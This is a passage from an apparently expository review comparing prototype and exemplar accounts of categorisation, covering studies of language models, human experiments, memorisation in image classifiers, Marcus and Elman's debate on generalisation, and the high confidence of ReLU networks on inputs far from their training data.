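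The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right for 73% of the categories for which people had produced up to five common answers, and for 61% of those with more than ten. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy also rose with the gap in availability, from 46.5% for pairs with a small gap to 52% for a medium gap and 61% for a large one. Each group had only 55 to 75 pairs, so a model that guessed could easily score between 43% and 57%. Only the pairs with a large gap give reasonable evidence that the models' output follows typicality.

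Pedrotti and colleagues tested behaviour and didn't measure hidden activities. Perplexity also depends on how common the words are. A model could give the sentence about a Labrador a lower perplexity than one about an obscure breed because "Labrador" occurs more often in its training text, without comparing either dog with a typical one.

### A category as a region

All these tests represent a category by one point, its centre. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and colleagues (2025) instead describe a category as a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a triangle or a pyramid. Every point in it is a weighted average of its corners, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the corners for "animal" are mammal, bird and fish, the category covers the whole triangle between them.

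The average of the members is still a point in this triangle, but its position depends on which members the researcher includes. If mammals are at (0, 0), birds at (10, 0) and fish at (0, 10), a list of eight mammals, one bird and one fish has its centre at (1, 1), about 9.1 from the fish. A list with equal numbers of each has its centre at (3.3, 3.3), about 7.5 from the fish. If another category's centre is at (0, 18), which is 8 from the fish, the nearest-centre rule misclassifies fish with the first list but not with the second, even though the hidden activities are the same.

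In a triangle like this, the members of a category can be well separated from everything else without being most common near the centre, and the centre may not correspond to any animal. The second of the four claims is that members cluster around a common average. A polytope is compatible with a weaker version of that claim, in which the average is a convenient summary of a region.

### Found by the researcher or used by the model

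Xu and colleagues' 92% shows that someone can compute useful centres from the human labels and the hidden activities, but the model did not compute them. The model did use the vector at the arrow, because its last layer turns that vector into the next word, but it produced "robin" rather than choosing among 18 categories. Xu and colleagues warn that language models don't necessarily use these representations when they write ordinary text.

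Their comparison with FastText, another method that gives each word a single fixed vector, illustrates the same problem. On the extended categories, nearest-centre classification of FastText vectors was 77.9% correct, compared with 90.6% for Llama 3 with 24 examples. A stored table of word vectors doesn't classify anything, but a researcher can still find centres in it that sort most of the objects correctly. Such centres can result from placing words with similar uses close together.

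The models' own choices can also be less accurate than a researcher's centres. Pedrotti and colleagues gave models up to ten kinds of a thing and compared the perplexity of sentences that named different categories. The best score for broad categories, such as plants and vehicles, was 64%, even though there were only 12. The best score for the 187 narrow categories was 98%, but an item's Italian name often contains the category's name. The languages, models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the 92%, but the 64% score shows why centres in the hidden layers can't replace a test of what the model does with a category.

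### What counts as an unseen input

The held-out items in the language studies are left out of an average but not out of the model's training data, whereas a held-out photograph is new to an image classifier. Llama 3 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which must have included "robin", "chair" and nearly every other word in these tests many times, along with sentences that state their categories. The typicality ratings date from the 1970s, so the training text may also have included discussions of them. These studies therefore don't test how a model responds to category members that were absent from its training.

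New sentences are easy to make, but they usually describe familiar things. Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write new definitions of the THINGS objects, and Llama 3 named 83.0% of them correctly, compared with 89.5% for the original definitions. The new wording was probably not in Llama 3's training data, but the objects and their names were. Similarly, Pedrotti and colleagues point out that the models couldn't have trained on their participants' answers, which had never been released. The models had still trained on the words, though.

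An invented word is closer to an unseen input, though a model breaks it into tokens it already knows. *KoAGE* (2026) tests language models on new Korean words and finds that two-thirds of its institutional terms are strings of nouns whose parts supply the meaning. A correct answer about such a compound may show only that the model can combine words it knows. Half of the colloquial words in *KoAGE* are blends and abbreviations, which hide some of their parts, and models did worst on these. Showing models the word in use raised accuracy by 13 percentage points for institutional terms and by 20 or 21 for the other two groups.

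*Words that make SENSE* (2026) separates its invented words from real ones more carefully. The researchers generated pronounceable strings, then removed any that were one letter away from a dictionary word, shared a stem with one or sounded like one. The remaining strings still followed English sound and letter patterns, which the generator preserved. People can associate some meaningless words with a particular sense, and the study uses BERT's vectors to predict these associations.

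Adding a new token avoids familiar parts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes a method called neologism embedding learning, which adds a word to the model's vocabulary and trains only that word's input vector while every other weight stays fixed. Before this training, the new vector has no connection to any category. Afterwards the word is no longer unseen, but anything the model does with it beyond the training examples depends on layers that were trained without it. Saxe and colleagues' "blick" experiment used a similar arrangement. The 2025 method is meant to create words for concepts that people or models lack, but an experimenter could also use it to add an unfamiliar member to a known category.

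### Experiments with invented words

*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash could place invented words in grammatical classes. One class was adjectives like "asleep", which normally can't come before a noun (we say "the child is asleep" but not "the asleep child"). The models distinguished 20 invented adjectives of this kind from 20 invented ordinary ones with 90% to 100% accuracy. They also classified 40 invented verbs as describing either a transfer of something or a way of moving with someone, and got all 40 right in every case.

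The models therefore extended known classes to words that were almost certainly not in their training data. But they could have done this without a prototype. The context sentences for the verbs described the event, so a model could use the meaning of the surrounding words. For the adjectives, the spelling may have been enough. The researchers recorded the models' text answers and didn't test whether the new words' hidden activities lay near the centre of the class.

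*Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) gave models that process both images and text an invented name for one pictured object, then showed them altered versions of that object. Models that adopted the name generally kept using it for the altered versions, but less often the more a version differed from the original. Prototype and exemplar accounts both predict this gradual decline, because the only known member of a category is both its average and its only exemplar. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter would have to teach the name with several different objects and then test their average.

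The same study found that models used invented names most often for novel objects and least often for familiar ones, which already had names. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues paired an object's definition with a random string, Llama 3 copied the string if that was the only example in the prompt, but returned to the ordinary word as they added correct examples for other objects. *KoAGE* also reports that a model can keep its earlier analysis of a familiar word even when the prompt gives the correct new definition. Renaming a familiar object is therefore a poor substitute for a new category, because the result also depends on how strongly the model associates the object with its old name.

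None of these experiments with invented words compares a new word's hidden activity with a category centre. An experimenter could do this by putting the word into sentences that describe a bird without using "bird" or the name of any bird, then comparing the word's vector in a hidden layer with the average vectors for the names of real birds, fish and tools in the same sentences. The experiment would also need a control that replaces the invented word in those sentences with a neutral phrase such as "this thing". Without this control, a vector near the bird centre might reflect only that the sentence is about a bird.

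## Prototypes or remembered examples

A network that labels a new bird correctly may be comparing it with an average bird or with particular birds from its training set. Psychologists have argued over the same two explanations of human categorisation since the 1970s. They turned both into formal models and found them hard to tell apart from behaviour alone.

### A memory that keeps every episode

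Hintzman built a simulation of human memory, called MINERVA 2, that stores a separate trace of every experience instead of averaging them. Seeing the same item twice leaves two traces. A trace is a list of features with values of +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means the feature is missing. In the main simulations, each trace has 10 features for the category's name and 13 for the pattern.

To test the memory, the program sends in a probe, such as a pattern without a name. It compares the probe P with every trace T and gives each trace a similarity S and an activation A:

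S = (sum of P · T over all features) / N

A = S³

N is the number of features that are non-zero in the probe, the trace or both. The memory's output, called the echo, is the sum of all the traces, each multiplied by its activation. When the probe is a pattern, the echo also contains values for the ten name features, and the program picks the category whose name correlates best with them.

Cubing the similarity makes the closest traces dominate. Traces with similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 get activations of 0.512 and 0.008, a ratio of 64 to 1. Without the cube, the ratio would be 4 to 1.

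Hintzman made three categories with three, six and nine training examples. Each example differed from its category's prototype in four of the 13 pattern features. He then probed the memory with only a category's name. In a typical run with the nine-member category, the echo differed in sign from the prototype on only one feature, compared with four for each stored example. Over 20 runs, the correlation between echo and prototype averaged 0.62 for the category with three examples, 0.73 for six and 0.79 for nine.

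This prototype follows from the formulas. The name matches every trace of its category on ten of 23 features, so they all get the same activation, (10/23)³ or about 0.08. Traces from the other categories usually get much less. The echo is therefore close to a plain sum of the category's members, which points in the same direction as their average. The program computes the average when it receives the name and doesn't keep it afterwards.

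When the probe is a pattern, the activations are no longer equal. A training pattern matches its own trace on all 13 pattern features, which gives that trace an activation of (13/23)³, or 0.18. The prototype matches each trace of its category on nine features and differs on four, so each trace gets an activation of only (5/23)³, or 0.01. Nine such traces add up to only 0.09. Immediately after learning, the trained patterns have an advantage over the prototype, as they commonly do in people.

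Hintzman simulated forgetting by setting each stored feature to 0 with 75% probability. Across 300 simulated learners, accuracy fell less on the prototypes than on the trained patterns. A trained pattern depends mostly on one trace, which may have lost the features that matter, whereas the prototype is moderately similar to several traces that have lost different features. MINERVA 2 produces this difference with one kind of memory and one rate of forgetting, although psychologists had taken the same difference in people as a sign that learners form a prototype that fades more slowly than their memories of examples.

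It also reproduced people's ranking of new patterns, from prototypes down to severe distortions, and their better performance on new members of larger categories. So a prototype effect doesn't establish that a system stores a prototype, even when it comes with all the usual findings about forgetting and category size.

One of Posner and Keele's findings seemed to contradict this account. Their learners did better on new patterns after training on more varied ones, but MINERVA 2 did worse. Hintzman replied that Posner and Keele had trained people to a fixed level of accuracy, so the group with the more varied patterns also had more practice. When he stored ten copies of each moderately distorted pattern in the model and one copy of each mildly distorted one, the more varied training gave better results in nine of twelve tests. He also cited a 1984 experiment by Homa and Cultice in which the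 number of trials was constant and people did better after training on the less varied patterns.

Changes in typicality are harder to explain with a single stored prototype. Roth and Shoben found in 1983 that people rated coffee the most typical beverage, followed by tea and then milk. After reading about a truck driver who had a doughnut and a drink at a truck stop, they ranked milk above tea. MINERVA 2 showed a similar reversal when Hintzman added context features to each trace. A prototype account could explain the reversal by storing a separate average for each context, but the relevant contexts would have to be known in advance. A memory that stores separate traces avoids this requirement because it can form a different average for each probe.

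Hintzman allowed that people can store abstractions, because thinking about a typical dog is an experience and leaves a trace like any other.

### Categories of one, six and 24 patterns

Knapp and Anderson expected their additive memory to behave like an exemplar model after a few examples and like a prototype model after many. They tested this in their second experiment, with usable data from 15 people. Participants learned three categories containing one, six and 24 dot patterns. To keep exposure equal across categories, Knapp and Anderson showed the single pattern 24 times, each of the six patterns four times, and each of the 24 patterns once. After these 72 trials with feedback, participants classified old patterns, new patterns and the prototypes, this time without feedback.

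Overall accuracy was almost the same for the three categories, at 88%, 88% and 91%. But as the number of patterns in the category increased, accuracy fell on the old patterns and rose on new patterns and prototypes. Everyone classified the single old pattern correctly every time. Accuracy was higher on the prototypes than on the other new patterns, by about the same margin in all three categories.

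The additive memory predicts this, but Knapp and Anderson conceded that several models do. In a pure prototype model, the average of a one-pattern category is that pattern, so people should do best on it. The true prototype lies about 25 screen units from that pattern and a typical new pattern lies about 39 units from it, so people should do second best on the prototype. As the category grows, the learner's average approaches the true prototype, and old and new patterns end up equally far from it.

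An exemplar model can explain the same results. A new pattern is more likely to resemble a stored pattern when the category has 24 of them than when it has only one. Old patterns also have less of an advantage over new ones in the large category, because people have seen each old pattern once instead of 24 times.

Participants also had to classify unrelated random patterns, and they put 6% in the one-pattern category, 31% in the six-pattern category and 63% in the 24-pattern category. MINERVA 2 is also biased towards larger categories, which Hintzman attributes to their greater number of traces. That explanation doesn't directly apply here, because each of Knapp and Anderson's categories would have left 24 traces. In an exemplar model, the bias would have to come from variety instead, because a random pattern is usually closer to the nearest of 24 different patterns than to one pattern stored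 24 times.

### Where the accounts part

To separate the two accounts, an experimenter needs a category whose average is far from its members. Suppose category A has members at 0 and 6 on a line, and category B has members at 2 and 2.4. Their means are 3 and 2.2. The table compares the nearest-mean rule with the exemplar rule, using exp(−distance) as similarity.

| New item | Distance to A's mean | Distance to B's mean | Label by nearest mean | Summed similarity to A | Summed similarity to B | Label by summed similarity |
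|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | B | 0.61 | 0.37 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | A | 0.10 | 0.92 | B |

The item at 0.5 is close to a real member of A but far from A's mean. The item at 3 is exactly at A's mean, so a prototype model rates it as the best possible example of A. The exemplar model clearly classifies it as B, because both members of B are nearby and both members of A are far away.

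The disagreement depends on how steeply similarity falls with distance. If we use exp(−0.1 · distance) instead, the item at 0.5 scores 1.53 for A and 1.69 for B, so both rules classify it as B. With such a shallow curve, the distant member of A still lowers the category's score. For this item, the two rules disagree only when the factor multiplying the distance exceeds about 0.52. Researchers usually fit this factor to the data, so an exemplar model can often imitate a prototype model. The reverse is harder, because a single average can't represent a category with members on both sides of its rival.

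Laboratory experiments have mostly favoured exemplar models. Many used a few simple features, such as the size of a shape and the angle of a line, and some had complicated category boundaries, which people could learn with enough practice. These experiments show what people can learn, but not that ordinary categories such as cats and trucks have members arranged like those of A.

### Half a million judgements of photographs

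In *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) compared the accounts on ordinary categories. About 2,570 people sorted the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10 into its ten classes, making 511,400 judgements, or about 50 per photograph. Most people agreed on most photographs, but some photographs were so blurred or unusual that opinions divided, and the models had to predict how they divided.

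Both kinds of model need coordinates for each photograph, but nobody can directly measure how a person's mind represents one. Battleday and colleagues tried five substitutes: the raw pixels, a hand-designed description of edges, the hidden code of a network trained without labels, and the last hidden layers of two image classifiers, AlexNet and DenseNet.

Their simplest prototype model used the ordinary distance to the class mean. Two more flexible versions measured the distance from a photograph y to the mean m as

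sum over features of (y − m)² / σ²

with a fitted width σ for each feature, so that a difference counts for less on a feature with a large width. One version used the same widths for all ten classes, and the other fitted separate widths for each class. The exemplar models compared each photograph with all the stored members of a class, about 1,000 comparisons per class, and one of them could also weight the features.

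The choice of features mattered far more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Both kinds of model predicted people's judgements well with the features from AlexNet and DenseNet and badly with the other three sets. Within each set, the flexible prototype models did about as well as the exemplar model. The best prototype model was 2% better than the exemplar model at predicting people's second most common answer, and 3% better than the classifier's own output.

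*Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (2019), an earlier version of the study, claimed that simple prototype models outperform exemplar models. The published version claims only that they perform comparably.

The most flexible prototype model stores more than an average for each class, because it also records how widely the class spreads along each feature. The DenseNet features have 456 dimensions, so with ten classes the model fits 4,560 widths, while the exemplar model fits 456 feature weights. Battleday and colleagues guarded against overfitting by testing on photographs they had left out of the fitting, and a penalty for extra parameters changed the results little. The babies' asymmetry between cats and dogs also required some record of how widely a class spreads.

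These results describe how people classify. The network supplies the space, and the researchers apply the prototype or exemplar rule to it, so a good fit is not evidence that DenseNet itself compares photographs with class means. The space may also favour prototypes, because AlexNet and DenseNet learned features that allow flat boundaries between classes, and a nearest-mean rule draws flat boundaries.

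Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that the flexible prototype models also matched the exemplar model on raw pixels and edges, features that nobody had designed for flat boundaries. This reply is not very convincing, because neither kind of model predicted people well with those features, and two models that predict poorly can easily score about the same.

Their simulations provide better evidence. They varied the complexity of artificial categories, the number of dimensions and the number of training examples. For complex categories in a few dimensions, the exemplar model came to outperform the prototype model as the number of examples grew. In many dimensions, the two models did equally well with many examples. A flat boundary is a severe restriction in two dimensions, but there are far more ways to place one in hundreds of dimensions, as the sonar data also showed.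 The laboratory evidence for exemplars may therefore depend partly on the use of simple stimuli.

### Prototypes and exemplars in the brain

Researchers who fit both models to behaviour and choose the one that fits better assume that a learner uses only one of them. Of two earlier brain-imaging studies, one had found only exemplar signals and the other only prototype signals. Bowman and colleagues looked for both in the same task, scanning people while they learned the two species of cartoon animal. They analysed data from 29 participants.

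For each test animal, the researchers calculated how closely it matched the stored prototypes under one model and the stored training animals under the other. They then looked for brain regions whose activity rose and fell with each value. This can distinguish the models even when they predict the same answer. For example, both models label the unseen prototype correctly with near certainty, but it matches a stored prototype perfectly and differs from every stored training animal.

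During learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus followed the prototype model, while activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex followed the exemplar model. Other research links the first two regions to combining related memories and the other two to keeping similar memories apart. In the final test, only the prototype signals remained statistically reliable.

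Behaviour changed in a similar way. During learning, people correctly classified 83% of the training animals and 77% of new animals equally far from the prototype. A pure prototype model predicts no such gap. By the final test the gap was no longer reliable, and the prototype model gave the better fit for 66% of participants.

The evidence for exemplar signals during learning is stronger than the evidence that the other two regions carry only prototypes. The exemplar signal was reliably stronger than the prototype signal in both exemplar regions, but the prototype signal's advantage in the prototype regions could have been due to chance. The two models' predictions are also closely related, and Bowman and colleagues excluded three people because the predictions for them correlated above 0.9. Still, the results make it plausible that a learner keeps both kinds of information about the same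 category.

### Leaving out single photographs

With artificial networks, researchers can remove a training example and train again, which nobody can do with a person. If the network relies on particular examples, removing one should change its answers to similar new images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, defined the influence of training image i on test image j as

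(chance of labelling j correctly with i in the training set) − (the same chance with i left out)

An image's influence on itself measures how much the network has memorised it. If the influence is near 1, the network labels the image correctly only when the image was in its training set.

Retraining separately for every image would take millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images. About 2,800 of these networks had trained on any given image and about 1,200 had not, which let the researchers use the same networks to estimate every image's influence. They did the same with 4,000 networks for MNIST and 2,000 for ImageNet.

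They then searched for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class. A pair counted only if the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and an influence on the test image of at least 0.15.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images affected | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of all test images (%) | 0.33 | 8.88 | 2.92 |
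| Affected by only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

When Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, overall test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. The removed images therefore helped the network mainly with a few particular test images.

Some of the pairs are artefacts of how people assembled the datasets. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of influences were lower, and those pairs usually looked very similar without coming from the same set of photographs.

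A class average over fixed features can't explain influences of this size. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a 70% sample contains about 350. If m is their average and m′ is the average without image h, then

m − m′ = (h − m′) / 350

Leaving out one image moves the average by about 0.3% of the distance between that image and the average. A shift this small could change a test image's label only if the test image was already almost exactly on a border.

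### Where the network keeps its examples

In a real network, leaving out an image also changes the hidden layers. Feldman and Zhang tested how much this matters. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its hidden layers, and trained 4,000 new linear readouts, each on a random 70% of the training images. An image left out of a sample was not used to train that readout, but it had already helped shape the hidden layers.

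With this method, only 38 training images reached a memorisation value of 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The new readouts classified 75.8% of the test images correctly, nearly the same as the original network, while fully retrained networks classified 72.3% correctly. Most of the memorisation had therefore happened before the last layer. The hidden layers had already moved the unusual training images close to the others in their class, so the readout could label them correctly without having trained on them.

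This makes neural collapse harder to interpret. In the last hidden layer, an odd photograph of a bee may lie close to the average bee, as we would expect from a prototype account. But it may be there only because the network was trained on that very photograph, and a similar new photograph may end up nearby for the same reason. A readout can work like a nearest-mean rule while the layers below it depend on individual examples.

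Memorising individual examples is also useful. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation values of at least 0.3, and removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing equally many random images. Feldman had proposed an explanation in 2019: a class contains many subgroups, some so rare that only one member appears in the training set. Nothing in the training set distinguishes such an image from a mislabelled one, so a network has to memorise both to do well on the rare subgroups.

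A defender of prototypes can accept all this by allowing several prototypes per class. If a subgroup has only one member, as in Knapp and Anderson's one-pattern category, its average is that member, and removing the member also removes the prototype. This reply fits the data but makes the prototype account much less distinctive, because a class with thousands of prototypes, many based on a single image, is hard to tell apart from a class of stored examples.

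The exemplar account also has a gap. For about 91% of the CIFAR-100 test images, Feldman and Zhang found no single memorised image with a large influence. An exemplar theorist can say that the network relies on many similar training images, so losing one makes little difference, while a prototype theorist can say that it uses an average. Leaving out one image at a time can't show which explanation is right.

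### Every output as a sum over examples

Pedro Domingos made a more general argument for the exemplar account in 2020. He argued that any model trained by gradient descent, the method of small error-reducing steps, is approximately a weighted sum over its training examples. The core of the argument is a few lines of calculus.

Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, and let g(x) be its gradient, the list of how fast f(x) changes with each weight. With squared error, one training step changes the weights by

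λ · (sum over training examples i of eᵢ · g(xᵢ))

where eᵢ is the current error on example i and λ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the output for any new input x changes by about

λ · (sum over i of eᵢ · K(x, xᵢ)), where K(x, xᵢ) = g(x) · g(xᵢ)

K measures how much a change that improves the output for xᵢ also alters the output for x. The final output is the starting output plus the contributions of every training example, added up over all the steps. An example contributes more when the network was wrong about it for longer and when K is large.

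For a network without a hidden layer or a constant, g(x) is simply x, and K is the inner product of the inputs. For a linear network with one hidden layer and one output,

K(x, x′) = |w₂|² (x · x′) + h(x) · h(x′)

where w₂ holds the output weights and h the hidden activities. The second term grows as training brings two items together in the hidden layer. The measure of similarity is therefore learned, which gives this argument an advantage over an exemplar model with fixed features.

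But the formula also covers networks that plainly use an average. In the earlier four-entry example, the weights after error correction are exactly the average of the four members. We can therefore describe the output as similarity to an average or as a sum over examples, as with Knapp and Anderson's memory. Every network trained this way has such a sum, so we can't conclude from the sum that a network works by remembering examples.

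The sum also differs from an ordinary exemplar model, where each stored example has a fixed weight and a fixed measure of similarity. In a network with hidden layers, K changes during training, and each error counts according to K at the time it occurred. If we use a single averaged K instead, each example's weight generally depends on the new input x as well. K also need not be largest for nearby inputs, because it is an inner product and can grow with distance from the origin.

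An example can also contribute a lot to the sum without the network depending on it. Suppose a training set contains two identical copies of a photograph, which contribute equally. If we remove one, the error on the other takes longer to disappear, so its contribution grows to replace the missing one, and the trained network's output can stay the same. Feldman and Zhang measure this dependence directly by retraining the network.

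A defender of the argument can answer that it was meant to show that the output for a new input comes from the training examples through a learned similarity, not that the network contains separate copies of them. K identifies which examples mattered and when. This helps trace a prediction back to its training data, but it doesn't tell us whether the finished network has compressed those examples into an average.

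### Examples in a prompt

A language model can also meet examples in its prompt, and there they do remain separate. Most current language models are transformers, which contain attention layers. For the token it is processing, an attention layer computes a vector q, called the query. Each earlier token has a key k and a value v. Leaving out a scaling factor, the layer's output is

(sum of exp(q · k) · v) / (sum of exp(q · k))

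If the prompt contains labelled examples and the values encode their labels, the share of the output that goes to label c is the sum of exp(q · k) over the examples of c, divided by the sum over all examples. This is the exemplar classifier with an inner product in place of a negative distance. If all the keys have the same length, exp(q · k) is proportional to exp(−½|q − k|²), so similarity falls with distance here too. With this similarity function, the item at 0.5 in the earlier example scores 0.88 for A and 0.49 for B, so it is labelled A, as it is under the exemplar rule.

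Attention makes an exemplar rule easy for a transformer to implement, but training determines the queries, keys and values, and later layers can transform the result. Llama 3 seems to do more than look up the closest example. In Xu and colleagues' random-string experiment, it returned to the ordinary word as the prompt included more correct examples for other objects. A pure exemplar rule would have kept favouring the string, because the matching definition was still in the prompt and the added definitions described different things. The added examples all paired a definition with its usual word, and Llama 3 seems to have followed that rule and taken the word itself from its weights.

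## Tests on inputs unlike the training examples

Prototype and exemplar accounts explain a network's answer to a new input by what that input is close to. Ordinary held-out photographs are a weak test of this idea, because most resemble training photographs with the same label. Closeness has more difficulty explaining a network's answers to three kinds of input: those far beyond the training examples, those that vary in a way no training example did, and those whose closest training examples have different answers.

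A network can respond correctly to inputs outside the range of its training data. The cognitive scientist Jeff Elman, in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), describes a network trained on a version of XOR, a task in which the right output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its four training points use the values 0.4 and 0.6 in place of 0 and 1. The network also correctly classifies other points in the same quadrants, such as (0.1, 0.9), which is well outside the training range. Its errors are usually in the small square between the four training points, where every point is close to a training example, so distance from the training data is a poor guide to where this network fails.

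XOR also shows why a prototype of the raw inputs may be useless. The inputs with output 1 are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and those with output 0 are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both pairs average to (0.5, 0.5).

### Copying even numbers

In *The Algebraic Mind*, Gary Marcus (2001) describes training a network to copy four-digit binary numbers. The network had one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with a few hidden units in between. All the training numbers were even, so they ended in 0. When he gave the network 1111, it generally answered 1110. He also showed people four such examples (1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself), and nearly all of them answered 1111 when given 1111.

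The error-correcting rule described earlier explains the mistake, because it changes the weights into each output unit according to that unit's own error. The target for the last digit is always 0, so training only ever makes the last output unit less active. The errors of the other three output units don't affect the last unit's weights, so what those units learn about copying doesn't carry over. They can influence the last unit only by shaping the hidden activities, and the last unit would still have to learn its own weights from those activities.

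Something similar happens at the input. Training changes each weight from the last input unit in proportion to that unit's activity, which is always 0 in the training examples. The weights therefore never change, so turning the unit on for the first time has no useful effect.

Similarity to the training examples predicts the network's answer very well, but it can't explain the answer people give. The training number closest to 1111 is 1110, and every training output ends in 0, so any weighted average of those outputs must also end in 0.

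The failure depends on how the network represents numbers. Suppose a single input unit represents the whole number by its activity, so that 1110 becomes 14, and one connection links it to a linear output unit. Training on even numbers sets the weight to 1, and the network then copies 15 or 1,000 correctly. Marcus points out that such a network can't learn arbitrary pairings, such as names with telephone numbers. His criticism therefore applies to networks that spread a quantity over several units and are trained with the standard rule, including many of the models of language and thought he was discussing.

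He also cites an experiment in which he and his colleagues played seven-month-old babies two minutes of three-syllable "sentences". Some babies heard only sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". The test sentences used only new syllables. Babies trained on ABA looked longer at a light when they heard "wo fe fe" than when they heard "wo fe wo", which suggests that they had learned the pattern and noticed when a sentence broke it.

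### Elman's reply

Marcus had first published this argument in 1998. Elman replied the same year that such failures are appropriate, because a network can't be expected to use an input that never varied during its training. Animals have the same limitation. Elman cites an experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised cats that never saw horizontal stripes. The cats' visual systems failed to develop cells sensitive to horizontal edges. Japanese speakers have difficulty telling "r" from "l", and nobody can see infrared light.

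He is right that the network hasn't malfunctioned. The last digit is never 1 in the training data, so predicting 0 is statistically sound, as Marcus himself says. But the comparison with cats doesn't fit the evidence about people. People shown 1111 easily perceive the last digit and copy it, while the network answers 1110.

Marcus also ran a version in which the last digit was sometimes 1 during training. An extra input specified whether the network should copy the number or invert it by swapping 0s and 1s. He trained the network to invert all 16 numbers, so the last input and output units were each on in half of those examples. He then trained it to copy only the even numbers, and it still failed to copy 1111.

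Elman's better argument is that the babies had relevant experience before the experiment. "Wo" and "fe" were new in the experiment, but they consist of speech sounds the babies had heard many times, whereas a network usually begins with random weights. Marcus tested a version of this idea with the kind of network Elman used, which predicts the next word. After training on sentences such as "a rose is a rose", it couldn't complete "a blicket is a". Training it beforehand on "the bee sniffs the blicket" didn't help. But this network had a separate unit for every word, so "blicket" and "rose" had nothing in common at the input. Elman had already said that this kind of code makes the problem especially severe, and that codes in which words share features are more realistic. The experiment doesn't show whether prior experience would help a network that uses shared features.

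Elman also reported a success with a network he trained on 1,000 sentences from a small artificial language. He chose sentences in which "boy" never appeared as a direct object. After 5,000 training steps, the network predicted human nouns other than "boy" after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 steps it predicted "boy" as well. By then the hidden activity for "boy" had become similar to that for "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", because all these words occur in many of the same contexts.

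The network generalised by similarity in the hidden layer, which fits a prototype account, although Elman didn't test whether a category average played any part. The novelty differed from that in Marcus's case because "boy" was a familiar word in a new position, where its neighbours in the hidden layer had already appeared. When Elman kept training the network on sentences without "boy" as an object, it stopped predicting the word in that position.

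### Confidence far from the training data

Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. The highest probability is the network's confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that confidence rises as an input moves away from all the training data in networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative sums into zero. If confidence measured closeness to a prototype, it would fall instead.

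The proof has four steps.

1. Each ReLU is either off or passes its sum on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between the two, the score for class c is a weighted sum of the inputs, v(c) · x + a(c). The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own weights v and constants a.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. The input moves outwards in a straight line. A straight line can't leave one of these regions and return to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one for good.
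3. In that last region, the score for class c is α · (v(c) · x) + a(c). The class with the largest v(c) · x increases its lead over every other class at a constant rate.
4. As the lead grows without limit, the confidence in that class approaches 100%.

Suppose the cat and dog scores along one such line are 2α + 1 and α + 5. At α = 1 the scores are 3 and 6, so the network classifies the input as a dog with 95% confidence. At α = 4 the scores are equal. At α = 10 they are 21 and 15, so the network classifies the input as a cat with 99.8% confidence.

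The result holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the region where the line ends up, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak. They also proved that a network of radial units behaves as we would expect from a prototype account. Far from all the network's centres, every unit's activity is close to 0, so the scores are nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

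A defender of prototypes could reply that confidence depends on comparing distances. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the strange picture at 30 has a larger difference between its squared distances to the two centres than a typical cat does, so a softmax based on squared distances would also assign it higher confidence. This reply keeps the nearest-mean rule but abandons the claim that an input gets a confident answer because it is close to a prototype.

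The theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on images within those limits. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. Training for the second network also included noise images, with a penalty for high confidence on them or on slightly altered versions of them.

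| Images | Ordinary training (%) | Training with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 26.3 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0 | 11.2 |

The ordinary network was more confident about noise than about photographs of unfamiliar objects, although noise looks nothing like an animal or a vehicle. The extra training lowered confidence on noise to chance level without reducing accuracy on the original task. It did not change confidence on CIFAR-100, whose images are much more like the training images.

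Retraining also didn't remove the effect that the theorem describes. When the researchers multiplied random noise by a growing factor, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network typically reached 99.9% confidence at a factor of 8, and the retrained one at 45. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the network, designed to outweigh the original classes far from the training data. The paper proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence. Ordinary networks wouldn't need the extra class if they measured closeness to prototypes.

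### A table of sums

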